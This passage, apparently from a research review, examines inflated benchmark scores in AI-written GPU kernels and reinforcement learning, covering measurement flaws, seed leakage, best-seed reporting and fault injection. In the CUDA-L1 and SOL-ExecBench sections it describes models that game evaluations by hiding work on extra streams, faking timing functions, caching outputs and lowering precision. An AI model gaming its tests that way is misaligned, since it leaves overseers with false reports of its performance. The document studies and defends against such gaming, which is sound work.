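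The paper also introduced a replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several starting states and input configurations and estimates running time in more than one way. It covers both forward passes, which produce a network's output, and backward passes, which are used to train the network. Before the hardware test, language models screen kernels for compilation, memory and numerical errors. This screening was correct 73% to 82% of the time in tests, so it can save computing time but can't replace the hardware test.

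*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels as a comparison for its own system. For each of 59 tasks, it took the fastest kernel that the archive marked as correct, checked it for gaming, and moved to the next fastest until one passed.

### CUDA-L1

In July 2025, a team called DeepReinforce released CUDA-L1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write faster GPU code. Its reward was the measured speed-up, so a fault in the timer affected what the model learned. The *CUDA-L1* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, still shows an early abstract that reports an average speed-up of 17.7x over all 250 KernelBench tasks and a peak of 449x. The later version of the paper (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 3.12x, a median of 1.42x and a peak of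 120x.

According to the later version, the model exploited the timer in the initial implementation by moving work to extra streams in 82 of the 250 generated programs (32.8%), which led to an overall speed-up of 18x. The team's fix makes the main stream wait for all the others before the end marker records its time. In the example above, the measured time would rise from 0.5 ms to 10 ms, and the 18x speed-up would become 0.9x. The model also took shortcuts by reducing the size of the task and by storing earlier results and returning them when a new input occupied the same memory address.

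A third of the programs is enough to produce such an average. If the other 168 averaged 3.12x, the 82 would need to average about 48x for the overall average to reach 18x. The median would change much less. Even if all 82 ranked at the top, the median would be near the 75th percentile of the remaining results, which is 2.25x in the corrected data. The early abstract gave no median.

Li and colleagues do not break down the fall from 17.7x to 3.12x, but the timing fix is the most likely main cause, because the early average is close to the 18x that they attribute to the timer. On the Hugging Face page, an outside tester reported that the benchmark timed extra streams without proper synchronisation, and that some kernels passed the output check with stored results but gave wrong answers afterwards. The team replied that it had fixed the synchronisation and added stronger baselines. In the later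 paper, the team also checks each program on 1,000 random inputs instead of five, which should remove some wrong programs, but it does not report the effect of this change separately.

The stronger baselines cannot explain the fall, because the 3.12x is still a comparison with ordinary PyTorch. They appear as separate results:

| Baseline | Mean speed-up | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch | 3.12x | 1.42x |
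| PyTorch's automatic compiler | 2.77x | 1.72x |
| The same compiler in its low-overhead mode | 2.88x | 1.67x |
| CUDA Graphs | 2.81x | 1.20x |

CUDA Graphs is an Nvidia feature that records a sequence of kernels and replays it with less delay between them. The outside tester had objected that CUDA-L1's programs used this feature while the reference did not. The objection matters for one of the paper's showcases, a 3.4x speed-up on an LSTM network. When Li and colleagues switched off CUDA Graphs, the speed-up disappeared, whatever other techniques they left on. The tester also corrected the timing and removed such built-in features on five randomly chosen tasks, and found speed-ups below 1.5x. Five tasks are too few to establish an average, but the result is close to the paper's own median.

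The corrected average still depends on faulty tasks. The 120x peak comes from task 83, where the model found that the answer is always zero and skipped the computation. Li and colleagues and the team's web page, DeepReinforce's *CUDA-L1* (2025), both present this shortcut as an impressive discovery. The next two largest speedups are 64x on the diagonal matrix task and 31x on task 80, whose answer is also always zero. Without these three tasks, the average would be about 2.3x.

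On a different GPU, Nvidia's H100, the paper's abstract gives an average speedup of 2.39x, while a later table gives 3.85x with a peak of 368x. Removing a single 368x result from the second average yields 2.39x, so one kernel probably accounts for the difference. The *CUDA-L1* abstract on the website of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, leads with the corrected 3.12x and also gives the median.

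### Repairs to the benchmark

Stanford Scaling Intelligence's update added a check based on the physical limits of the hardware. In its example, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion per second in the 16-bit number format used, so the calculation needs at least 0.138 ms. Moving the data through memory takes at least 0.03 ms, but this can overlap with the calculation, so the minimum is still 0.138 ms. If a kernel appears to finish faster than that, the measurement is wrong or the kernel has not done the work. The check would not catch the 18x example if the false time were still physically possible.

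Many of the original tasks ran so briefly that the fixed delay in starting a kernel made up much of the measured time. The developers enlarged these tasks and shrank the longest ones, aiming for 1 to 15 ms each on Levels 1 and 2. ReLU's runtime, for instance, rose from 0.013 ms to 6.97 ms. They also repaired tasks with constant or nearly constant outputs and added an option to draw test inputs from a wider range of distributions. METR's quality filters had earlier removed 43 tasks, but Stanford Scaling Intelligence kept those that reflected ordinary use and replaced a task only if it was beyond repair. The set that Zhang and colleagues examined in 2026 still contained three tasks whose output was always zero, which they excluded.

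Later benchmarks include routine checks for exploits. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) used automatic checks and a language-model reviewer to catch them, and rejected 589 agent submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common exploit, found in 6.4% of submissions, was to calculate at lower precision than the task required and convert the result back. Another 3.3% replaced the timing functions so that they reported false times, 2.5% hid work on other streams, and 1.6% returned stored outputs. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests code for Huawei's Ascend chips, includes such defences in its specification but withholds the details of what triggers them.

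*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) uses measurements that are hard to fake. It installs each kernel in software that serves language models to users, then measures how long the whole system takes to produce text and how accurate the model's answers are. If a kernel moves work to another stream, where a timer could miss it, the system must either wait for that work or produce wrong answers. The timing program runs in a separate process that the kernel cannot alter.

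### What survived correction

Some of the gains were real. On robust-kbench, Sakana's revised system reached a 2.5x speedup on forward passes, with smaller improvements on backward passes. Its kernels for one block of an image-recognition network kept their speedup on input sizes the system had not used during optimisation. The kernels for two simpler operations had smaller speedups on new sizes, which suggests the search had tuned them to the sizes it had used.

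Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed later accounting. They tested seven language models in May 2026 and measured speed-ups with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme values than an ordinary average. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 1.43x under the standard rules. Its score fell to 0.88x when they added hidden inputs, which included negative, very small and larger numbers, and used a faster PyTorch baseline. The faster baseline used TF32, a mode that can be switched on with one line of code. TF32 speeds up matrix multiplication on recent Nvidia chips but slightly reduces precision.

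On single operations, the hidden inputs alone cut GPT-5.5's score from 1.37x to 1.17x, and the new baseline lowered it further to 0.90x. On chains of operations, the new baseline alone cut the score from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the hidden inputs removed only another 0.03. Most of the overall inflation therefore came from the slow baseline, not from kernels that cheated. The benchmark's designers chose that baseline and the software measured it correctly, so the problem is more like the points in the boat race than the hole in the maze wall.

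After both changes, 453 kernels from the seven models still beat PyTorch. Two language models reviewed each kernel's code and agreed on six suspected exploits. Zhang and colleagues judged four of these to be real, which is under 1% of the kernels, but the count excludes any exploits that either reviewer missed.

*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) cites a separate benchmark of 176 tasks on which 46.6% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch. The paper also reports incorrect kernels that the grader marked as correct, so the output check was still a problem well after the first repairs.

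GPT-5.5 did better when the comparison used BF16, a 16-bit number format in which PyTorch already uses the chip's fast matrix hardware by default, reaching 1.63x on chains of operations. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to *fusion*, which combines several operations in one kernel so the GPU doesn't have to write each intermediate result to memory and read it back. The models in this study wrote five independent kernels per task and could not revise them after seeing errors or timings. Such feedback would probably produce faster kernels, but Zhang and colleagues warn that it could also help a model learn to circumvent the hidden tests.

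## Experiments on deterministic simulators and fixed seeds

GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel passed its test because every test input lay between 0 and 1. An agent in a simulator can also benefit from test conditions that are too alike. This can happen in four ways. The simulator may restore exactly the same state at every reset, so a memorised list of moves keeps working. The test seeds may overlap with the training seeds. Researchers may train an agent with many seeds and report only the best score. Finally, the agent may be able to read the seed or the random-number generator's internal state, and so predict events that should be random.

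Researchers have measured the effects of identical resets and of training on too few levels. There is less evidence on overlapping seeds and best-seed reporting. The closest documented case to an agent reading its seed is a robot benchmark that leaks the answer rather than the seed.

### Memorised moves in Atari

The original Atari console had no source of randomness, and the Arcade Learning Environment didn't add one. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that a game always starts in the same state and the same actions always have the same result. An *open-loop policy*, which plays a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what it observes, can therefore score well.

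Some members of the team had built an algorithm called the Brute to exploit determinism. It identifies each situation by the full history of actions and observations since the game began, without interpreting the screen, and stores these histories in a tree. Because nothing is random, it needs to visit a branch only once to learn exactly where it leads. The Brute works backwards through the tree to find the sequence with the highest total reward, then replays it, occasionally taking a random action to look for something better. In a 2015 comparison, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

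Machado and colleagues then introduced *sticky actions*. At each time step, the environment has a 0.25 probability of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. If a memorised sequence contains 20 changes of action, the chance that all 20 take effect on time is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. An agent that reacts to the screen is affected much less. Atari agents commonly choose an action once every four or five frames, while the stickiness applies to each frame, so a new action usually takes effect within a frame or two.

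The table compares the Brute with DQN, the first algorithm to reach human-level play on a large share of Atari games. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training, after 50 million frames.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
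| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic games, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, its score fell by 96% on Asterix and 90% on Space Invaders, and it came last on all five games. DQN's score fell by 11% on Asterix, and its small gain on Space Invaders is within the variation between runs. A third method, which learns from hand-designed image features, lost at most a fifth of its score on any game.

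The Brute's method stops working under sticky actions because the same choices lead to many different histories, which rarely repeat. Both algorithms trained with sticky actions from the start, so the Brute was not just replaying a sequence learned without them.

Researchers had earlier tried starting each test with a random number of do-nothing moves or partway through a human player's game. Machado and colleagues point out that the game is still deterministic after the start, and that methods like the Brute still perform well. In Freeway, the do-nothing moves have no effect. Random starts can expose a fragile routine, as they did for the network that found the Q\*bert bug, but they don't stop an agent from planning an exact sequence for each start. Replacing some actions with random ones prevents this, but it can also harm a good agent, because one wrong move in Q\*bert can send the player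 off the pyramid.

### StarCraft agents that see only the time

The Brute was designed to exploit determinism, so its scores don't show whether ordinary learning algorithms also rely on it. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested this in *SMACv2*, using the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, the benchmark of small battles in which agents had once let the built-in AI fight for them. They trained agents with two leading algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, but let each agent observe only its own identity number and the current time step. The agents could therefore learn a schedule of moves but could not react to anything on the battlefield.

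They compared these agents with others that received the usual observations as well as the time step. They ran the restricted version of QMIX only on maps that the restricted version of MAPPO had not completely solved.

| Result without battlefield observations | Maps |
|---|---|
| MAPPO wins as often as with observations | bane_vs_bane, 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z |
| MAPPO still wins often, but clearly less | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
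| QMIX performs well | 2c_vs_64zg, MMM2 |
| Neither algorithm learns a good policy | corridor, 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z |

The map names mostly list the units on each side, so 8m_vs_9m pits eight marines against nine. Agents without observations did significantly worse overall, but MAPPO and QMIX both failed to learn a good policy on only four of the 14 maps. On 2c_vs_64zg, MAPPO learned nothing without observations while QMIX did well, so one algorithm's failure does not prove that a map requires observation.

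In a second test, Ellis and colleagues examined QMIX's estimates of how much reward the team would still earn. They trained a separate model to predict these estimates using only the time step. The typical error peaked at about 15% of the average estimate and was 5% to 10% for most of an episode. The course of a battle was therefore largely predictable from the time step.

The agents did win these battles, so the wins are not false passes. But a high win rate on 2s3z is poor evidence that units can coordinate when each sees only part of the battlefield, which is what the benchmark was meant to test. The replacement benchmark, SMACv2, picks new unit types and starting positions for every episode, and an open-loop policy can no longer learn to win.

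### Memorised levels

Random levels help only if the test levels are new to the agent. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in small mazes. The seed determined each maze's layout, and the highest possible reward was always 2.1. Each agent trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and was tested on mazes from a separate pool of seeds. The table gives the average for the best three agents on the easiest type of maze, for two kinds of neural network. A convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image, while a fully connected one does not.

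| Training mazes | Training reward, both networks | Test reward, fully connected | Test reward, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

All eight sets of agents looked perfect by training reward. On new mazes, the agents trained on ten mazes did badly, while those trained on 10,000 did almost as well as in training.

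To test how much the agents could memorise, Zhang and colleagues flipped each object's reward at random in the training mazes. An object could be good in one maze and bad in another, but its reward stayed the same each time a given maze appeared. The agents therefore had no general rule to learn about which objects were good. They still earned a reward of about 2.0 when trained on 1,000 such mazes, but between −0.2 and −0.1 on the test mazes. With 10,000 training mazes, the training reward fell to about 1.2 or 1.3, so the agents were starting to reach the limit of what they could memorise.

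When Zhang and colleagues retested overfitted agents on their training mazes with sticky actions, random starting positions or both, the scores stayed high, so these changes did not expose the overfitting. An agent that recognises the maze can recover after a repeated move and continue to the objects it remembers. Sticky actions can therefore detect the Brute but miss an agent that has memorised levels, and only testing on new levels reliably distinguishes memorisation from general skill.

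*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends that researchers state which environments they used for training and which for evaluation, ideally with no overlap, and compare algorithms only on the evaluation environments. Using separate seeds does not guarantee that the two sets don't overlap, because different seeds can generate the same level.

*RLiD* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, reports an overlap between training and benchmark boards in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The 65,535 training seeds produced only 21,495 distinct boards, which included 104 of the benchmark's 124 distinct boards (84%). Removing 256 seeds that the project had used to select models reduced the overlap by one board. When the audit also counted rotated and reflected copies, 122 of the benchmark's 128 puzzles matched a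 training board. These figures show seed leakage but not how much it raised any score, since an agent doesn't necessarily remember a board it saw in training.

Even when test levels are distinct from training levels, they can be too similar to them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises researchers who train agents to manage communication networks to hold out whole scenarios as well as seeds. The test set might contain link failures or rare congestion that the training set lacks. A low score on this harder test may mean that the agent never had the chance to learn the relevant skill.

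### A memory advantage that was mostly a clock

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) shows that even a clean split between training and test levels can leave it unclear what a score measures. The experiment used XLand-MiniGrid, a fast simulator of small grid worlds. The agent had 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball on a 7 × 7 grid and saw only a 5 × 5 patch in front of it. The ball was often out of sight, so an agent that remembers what it has seen should have an advantage.

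Reveron-Fonseca compared an LSTM, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, with an MLP, a simpler network that responds only to the current view. Both networks were trained with the same 30 seeds. On 64 test maps, the LSTM succeeded 84.0% of the time and the MLP 58.9%. The LSTM was ahead on 29 seeds and tied on the remaining one, so the 25-point gap was clearly not due to chance.

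But the LSTM was also about four times larger, and it could count steps. Time matters because the reward for success at step *t* is 1 − 0.9*t*/32, which falls from 0.97 at the first step to 0.13 at step 31. The same view is worth more early in an episode than late. An MLP without a clock has to average the two values, which makes its training signal less accurate.

In a second experiment, Reveron-Fonseca trained the agents for longer and varied their size, memory and access to the time step:

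| Agent | Success without the time step | Success with the time step |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.0% | not tested |
| LSTM with its memory erased at every step | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| MLP of the same size as the LSTM | 65.1% | 91.7% |
| Small MLP | 61.9% | 90.7% |

When given the time step, the MLP of equal size came within 3.3 points of the LSTM (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 6.0). The original 25-point gap came from an experiment with shorter training and different maps. In the second experiment, the gap between the LSTM and the small MLP was 34 points, so the reduction under matching conditions is even larger. Reveron-Fonseca attributes 78% of this gap to the time step, 9% to the larger network and 13% to whatever else the LSTM does.

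The simulator and grader worked correctly and the scores were right, but it would have been wrong to attribute the whole gap to remembering the scene. The experiment covered one task, one training algorithm and very small networks, so the clock may matter less in other settings, especially where the reward does not fall with time.

The figures in the table come from 64 *sealed maps*. Reveron-Fonseca generated them without loading any agent, compared their layouts with the study's 192 other maps and discarded duplicates. This guards against the overlap found in Sokoban. Before running the agents on the maps, Reveron-Fonseca fixed the analysis and stored its hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The software blocks the maps from being opened again for a different analysis. The tests that gave a clock to the small MLP and the erased LSTM came after the main result was known,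 so they are weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

### How much of a score is noise

Reveron-Fonseca also measured how much the scores in the first experiment depended on chance. After training, each agent played the same 64 maps three more times with new random numbers for its choice of actions. This separates several sources of variation. Some training seeds produce better agents, some maps are harder for everyone, some agents do unusually well on particular maps, and the same agent on the same map can succeed once and fail the next time. For an average over *S* training seeds, *M* maps and *R* attempts per map, the variance is:

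σ²(seed)/*S* + σ²(map)/*M* + σ²(seed × map)/(*SM*) + σ²(noise)/(*SMR*)

For the MLP, the noise variance was 0.1313. Averaging over 64 maps divides this by 64, so the score from one evaluation of one agent has a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points. A trained MLP's score can therefore easily shift by several points between evaluations even when the agent is unchanged.

The map term does not depend on *S*, so more training runs cannot reduce it. With 64 maps, the MLP's map variance of 0.0911 gives a 95% margin of about ±7.4 points. When two agents play the same maps, the maps' shared difficulty cancels, but a claim about how well either agent would do on new maps requires more maps.

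Reveron-Fonseca estimates that, with one evaluation per run, detecting a true gap of 20 points between the two agents takes 3 seeds, a gap of 10 points takes 11, and a gap of 5 takes 43. Verdicts on whether a run had "acquired" the task were far less reliable. New random numbers changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs, and detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that acquire the task would take 93 seeds.

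### Reporting the best seed

This variation makes it easy for researchers to inflate a result, even by accident. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) explain in *Let's Play Again* that when someone scores several agents and keeps the highest score, that score is biased upwards because the winner was probably lucky as well as good. The bias grows with the number of agents and the variability of their scores, and it favours erratic agents over steady ones.

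The MLP's results show roughly how much picking the best seed can inflate a score. Its scores had a mean of 58.9% and a standard deviation of 8.2 points across seeds. If they follow a bell curve, the best of ten seeds will score about 71.5% on average, which is 12.6 points above the mean. Reveron-Fonseca attributes 37% of the variation between seeds to evaluation noise, so nearly 5 of those points should vanish when someone tests the same agent again on the same maps. The other 8 points come from an agent that really is better than average on those maps. They aren't evidence of a better algorithm, since its next training run should again score about 59%.

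Patterson and colleagues found a possible case when they tried to reproduce the published results of Soft Actor-Critic, a popular algorithm for controlling robots, on a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah. Their average over 30 seeds was lower than the published one. It came close once they added 10,000 random moves at the start of training, a step that was in the public code but not in the paper. Their runs still varied more than the published ones, but the match was closer when they kept only the best 5 of their 30 seeds.

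That match doesn't prove that the original team selected its seeds. The original paper used five runs and plotted the range from worst to best, and five runs will usually have a narrower range than 30 even without selection. Patterson and colleagues do, however, cite earlier work that found code in RLLab, a widely used library, for trying many seeds and reporting only the best.

*RLDISCOVER* (2026) measured the bias from a similar kind of selection. It uses language models to generate new learning algorithms and picks the highest-scoring program for each task. When the researchers evaluated nine winners again, seven scored lower than during selection, by 0.001 to 0.071 on the paper's fitness scale, and two scored higher. The losses were small, and the paper reports the new scores. In another case, using too few seeds made a program look worse. On Mountain Car, where a small car must rock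 back and forth to climb a hill, a run scores around −130 if it solves the task and exactly −200 if it fails. One program averaged −178.6 over three seeds and −144.9 over ten because two of the first three runs had failed.

The usual remedy is to choose a setting on one set of seeds and report its result on another. Patterson and colleagues recommend this as a starting point, but they warn that the first round may not pick the best setting, and the second round's narrow error bars will not reveal this. Other papers avoid picking the best run. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports the final result of all three training seeds. *WATERFALL* (2026), which has an AI model judge recordings of trained agents, trains up to ten seeds and shows the judge the run closest to the median.

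### Separate random generators

Using the same seed for two agents does not guarantee that they face the same tasks. Many programs draw all their random numbers from one generator, which produces one sequence. Patterson and colleagues describe a comparison between two neural networks of different sizes in Puddle World, a simple navigation task. Both programs start from seed 0, but initializing the larger network's weights uses more random numbers. When the environment then draws a starting position, the two programs have reached different points in the sequence, so the agents start in different places even though the environment's code is the same.

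The solution is to give the agent and the environment separate random number generators. The environment then produces the same starting positions however the agent uses its own generator. If the environment also draws random numbers during an episode, agents may still end up in different situations, but because they acted differently.

Shared conditions also make comparisons more precise. The variance of the difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If both scores have a standard deviation of 8 points and are independent, the difference has a variance of 128. If easy and hard starts affect both agents alike, so that the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls to 64 and the researcher needs about half as many runs. A shared generator removes this benefit. The differences in starting position do not systematically favour either agent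 and average out over many runs, but with three or five runs they can easily decide the winner.

### Agents that could read hidden information

A shared generator could also let an agent cheat. A computer's "random" numbers follow from the generator's internal state, so an agent with access to that state could predict every future draw and know where an enemy will appear or which box will hold the prize. An agent that can run code might find the seed in a configuration file and generate the test level in advance. None of these studies reports an agent doing either.

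The nearest case is a leak in the robot benchmark *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026). Most of its 90 simulated tasks show the robot a cue, such as a colour, and then hide it to test whether the robot remembers. The software also sends two diagnostic values that are not meant for the agent. On six tasks that are supposed to hide the cue, one of these values contains the target colour or the sequence of shapes throughout the episode. An agent that takes in everything the environment sends can read the answer at every step and needs no memory.

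Cherepanov and colleagues tell users to remove both values and to discard any results on those six tasks obtained with the values present. A reader could not detect the shortcut from the score alone. Their own test agent received only camera images and the position of the robot's arm and gripper, so the leak did not affect it, and they do not report any other agent that exploited it.

By coincidence, tasks without diagnostic information fill both slots with 4242424242, the same number as the benchmark's first evaluation seed. An agent could therefore observe a seed, but it would learn nothing about the current episode because the number never changes. A leak matters only if the value helps predict what will happen next and the agent can use it.

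### Public or hidden test seeds

The robot benchmark publishes its evaluation seeds. Its standard procedure uses 50 episodes per task, and each episode keeps the same seed from run to run, so an independent group using the same software gets the same starting states. Exact replication makes errors much easier to find. When Reveron-Fonseca repeated six pilot runs, the final weights matched bit for bit, which also showed that saving extra copies of the agents had not disturbed their training. Any difference would have had to come from the software or hardware. A regression test can automate such checks.

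But teams may tune their agents to public seeds. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of an agent, each with a true success rate of 50%. On 50 episodes, the standard error is about 7 points, so the best version will score around 63% if the results are independent. The team would seem to have gained 13 points from changes that made no difference, even if no agent had memorised anything. Running more episodes reduces this effect. *WATERFALL* uses 1,000 per training seed where it can, which keeps the standard error below 1.6 points. However, even a very long test on a fixed set of levels does not show how the agent would do on new ones.

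Hidden seeds prevent tuning and memorisation as long as they stay hidden. But a team learns a little about the hidden test each time it submits an agent and sees the score, and after enough submissions the hidden seeds are no better than public ones. Outsiders also have to trust whoever runs the test, because nobody else can discover whether the hidden levels include an impossible task or, as in Sokoban, duplicates of the training levels.

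Reveron-Fonseca's procedure keeps most of the benefits of both secrecy and openness. Reveron-Fonseca kept the maps sealed until the analysis was fixed, then released every saved agent and the outcome of every episode for others to check. Each sealed set can serve as a clean test only once, so the next study needs new maps. Simulators that generate levels automatically can supply them easily. Benchmarks built by hand take more work to replace, so the best compromise for them is probably a public development set with a small hidden set for final claims.

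## Experiments that inject faults or swap simulator versions

Unlike the seed experiments, some experiments change the simulator's code, either by injecting faults or by running one algorithm on two versions of the same benchmark. Researchers usually compare versions because someone has altered the benchmark and results from different papers no longer agree.

### Planted faults between environment and trainer

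At every step, the environment exchanges observations, rewards and actions with the program that trains the agent, called the *trainer*, and signals when an episode has ended. In robotics, the two programs often run on different machines. Many faults in this exchange raise no error message, so people usually assume that everything works if the agent learns. Gou and Lu had made this assumption themselves, and they tested how reliable it was.

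The experiments used four simulated tasks. In Pendulum, the agent swings a rod upright and balances it. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner, Hopper is a one-legged jumper, and Pusher is a seven-joint arm that pushes an object to a goal. Each run had one planted fault, a method that software engineers call mutation testing. Most faults replaced an observation, action, reward or final observation with a wrong value, which could be zero, the value from the previous step, the value from another copy of the environment, or a rounded version of the right value. Other faults added a false episode end, omitted a real one, labeled a time limit as a genuine ending, or skipped a step and substituted a made-up result.

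Three of the tasks had 21 such faults. Hopper had 23 because its robot can fall over, which gives an episode more ways to end. Gou and Lu applied each fault to a single value in the whole run, to 1% of values, and to every value. On Pendulum they also tried 0.1% and 10%. With three seeds for each combination, there were 900 faulty runs. Training on one machine was exactly repeatable, so they could compare each faulty run with a fault-free run from the same seed.

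Two of their checks use only the learning curve. The *gain threshold* flags a run if its return rises by less than a fixed amount during training (500 points on Pendulum). The *seed-spread* check flags a run if its final return is more than three standard deviations from the mean of ten fault-free seeds. When some values were still correct, the gain threshold caught at most 10% of faulty runs on any task, and the seed-spread check at most 21%. On Pendulum, the only fault the gain threshold caught at these doses was the invented episode end. Even with every value wrong, the gain threshold caught only 33% to 48% of runs.

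The checks missed so much because ordinary variation between seeds hides the faults. On Hopper, changing one value moved the final return by a median of 197 points, but the standard deviation between fault-free seeds was 259 points.

### Good policies with false records

Gou and Lu then tested every trained agent for 50 episodes on a clean copy of its environment. Of the 728 faulty runs that had passed both curve checks, 723 produced agents that scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free ones. The other five were all on Pendulum and may have been due to unlucky random seeds. Three standard deviations is a lenient limit, so some of the 723 agents could have been moderately worse than normal.

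At least one curve check had flagged each of the other 106 agents that fell below the limit. The curve checks therefore detected 106 of the 111 clearly damaged agents, which makes them a good test of whether a fault has ruined the agent. They are a poor test of whether the software works, because they missed 728 of the 900 faulty runs.

A fault can make the published record wrong even when it doesn't harm the agent. The final network weights differed from those of the fault-free run in 888 of the 900 cases, so nobody could reproduce those agents from a correct description of the experiment. Reward faults also changed the logged training returns, which papers often report.

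The most extreme fault set every reward to zero, which made the logged return the best possible. On Pendulum, which gives only penalties, that return is 0, but the agents had learned nothing and scored between −1,196 and −1,639 on the clean environment. On Pusher, where the best possible return is also 0, they scored between −99 and −129. Someone who read only the final return would have thought the agents were perfect, but both curve checks flagged the Pendulum runs because the curve never rose and a return of 0 was far better than any fault-free seed achieved.

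Smaller errors in the log are harder to notice and can raise or lower the score. Gou and Lu also injected a fault that left the first reward of each episode out of the trainer's log. On Pendulum, this can't lower the reported return, because the missing reward is a penalty or zero. On a task with positive rewards, the same fault lowers the reported return. If the fault affects only one of two methods in a comparison, its effect looks like a difference between the methods.

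### The step ledger

Gou and Lu recommend a *step ledger*, a check that doesn't use the score. It consists of two records. A small program around the environment records each observation and result the environment sends and each action it receives. A second program records what the trainer sends and receives. If the environment gave a reward of −3.2 at step 40,517 and the trainer received 0, comparing the records shows which step and field went wrong. The comparison finds this error even though it might change the final return by less than a change of seed would.

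A fault of this kind is by definition a difference between the two records, so a working ledger must catch it. The experiment tested whether ledgers did so in practice and how much training time and storage they added. Gou and Lu kept ledgers for 585 faulty runs on Pendulum, Hopper and Pusher. The ledgers caught every fault and located the first wrong value each time, with no false alarms in 81 runs without such a fault. They added a median of 3% to training time on Pendulum and took up about 150 MB per run on Hopper. They also worked on Pendulum when the environment ran on a laptop and the trainer on a workstation.

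Other checks were less complete:

| Check | What it compares | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Byte identity | Final weights with those of a fault-free run from the same seed | 12 Hopper runs in which the trainer never used the wrong value, and all errors in the log |
| Episode record | Number, length and return of episodes at the environment with those in the trainer's log | Wrong observations and actions, and some errors in episode ends |
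| Step ledger | Every step on both sides | Errors in the trainer's log |

Checking for byte identity also requires a fault-free run on the same machine for comparison. Two builds of the MuJoCo physics engine differed by less than 10⁻¹⁵ at the first step, and in a test on Pendulum across two machines, even a fault-free run ended with different weights. The episode record catches every log fault that the ledger misses.

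None of these checks can find an error inside the environment. If an agent walks through a hole in the maze wall, both halves of the ledger record the same illegal move, so they match. The ledger would therefore not have detected the exploits in hide-and-seek or NetHack.

### The same faults in working libraries

The planted faults resemble ones that programmers have made by accident. Gou and Lu found some in their own code and in Gymnasium, the standard library of reinforcement-learning environments. They also list faults that other people had reported in five libraries or code bases for training several agents at once:

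| Software | What went wrong without an error message |
|---|---|
| Gymnasium 1.3 | In one reset mode, the log left out the first reward of most episodes |
| RLlib | An agent with no previous observation received a reward of 0 instead of its real reward |
| RLlib 2.53 | The log gave one agent's return when it should have given the sum over several |
| Tianshou 0.4.2 | Rewards that an agent earned during its opponent's move disappeared |
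| PettingZoo 1.22 | A conversion step turned some continuous actions into whole numbers |
| SuperSuit | Information from the next episode overwrote the final observation |
| MAPPO's code for SMACv2 | The trainer treated filler steps for dead agents as real experience |

To confirm the Gymnasium fault, Gou and Lu built an environment that gives rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 over five steps, so every episode should have a return of 15. They ran two copies for three episodes each. The logged return was 15 for the first episode in each copy and 14 for the other four episodes. Gymnasium's developers had already corrected the code, and the fix came out in version 1.4. Gou and Lu don't estimate how many published scores any of these faults changed.

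Gou and Lu's main result, that most faults leave the agent intact, may not hold more widely. They chose the faults themselves and used one training algorithm, three seeds and simple tasks that give a reward at every step. In a maze that gives a reward only at the goal, losing that reward can erase everything the agent could have learned from the episode. They also warn that the result may not carry over to agents that see images or to real robots.

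Another limit is that the researchers chose in advance which values to corrupt, so the agents could not trigger a fault on purpose or learn to exploit it. The Q\*bert bug and the faulty GPU timer raised scores so much because a search process found them and kept using them. Random corruption mostly acts like noise, so its small effect on agents doesn't suggest that exploitable bugs are harmless.

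### Meta-World's two reward functions

Published results from before and after a change to an environment can look comparable when they aren't. Meta-World is a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or putting an object in a particular place. Researchers use it to train one agent on ten tasks (MT10) or all 50 (MT50) at once, and they report the average success rate.

The original developers wrote one reward function, for picking up an object and moving it, and adapted it to the other tasks by removing steps. For some tasks, an agent could optimise this reward without succeeding often. The developers later replaced these rewards (V1) with a new set (V2). In the pick-and-place task, V1 gives up to about 1,200 points per step and V2 at most 10. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the switch to V2 was one of many undocumented changes,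 and that researchers went on to compare V1 and V2 scores as if they came from the same benchmark.

McLean and colleagues reimplemented several training methods and ran each on both sets of rewards with ten seeds. Three of the methods, Soft Modularization, PaCo and MOORE, are network designs that let an agent share some of what it learns between tasks. The published scores in the table come from the 2024 paper by Hendawy, Peters and D'Eramo that introduced MOORE.

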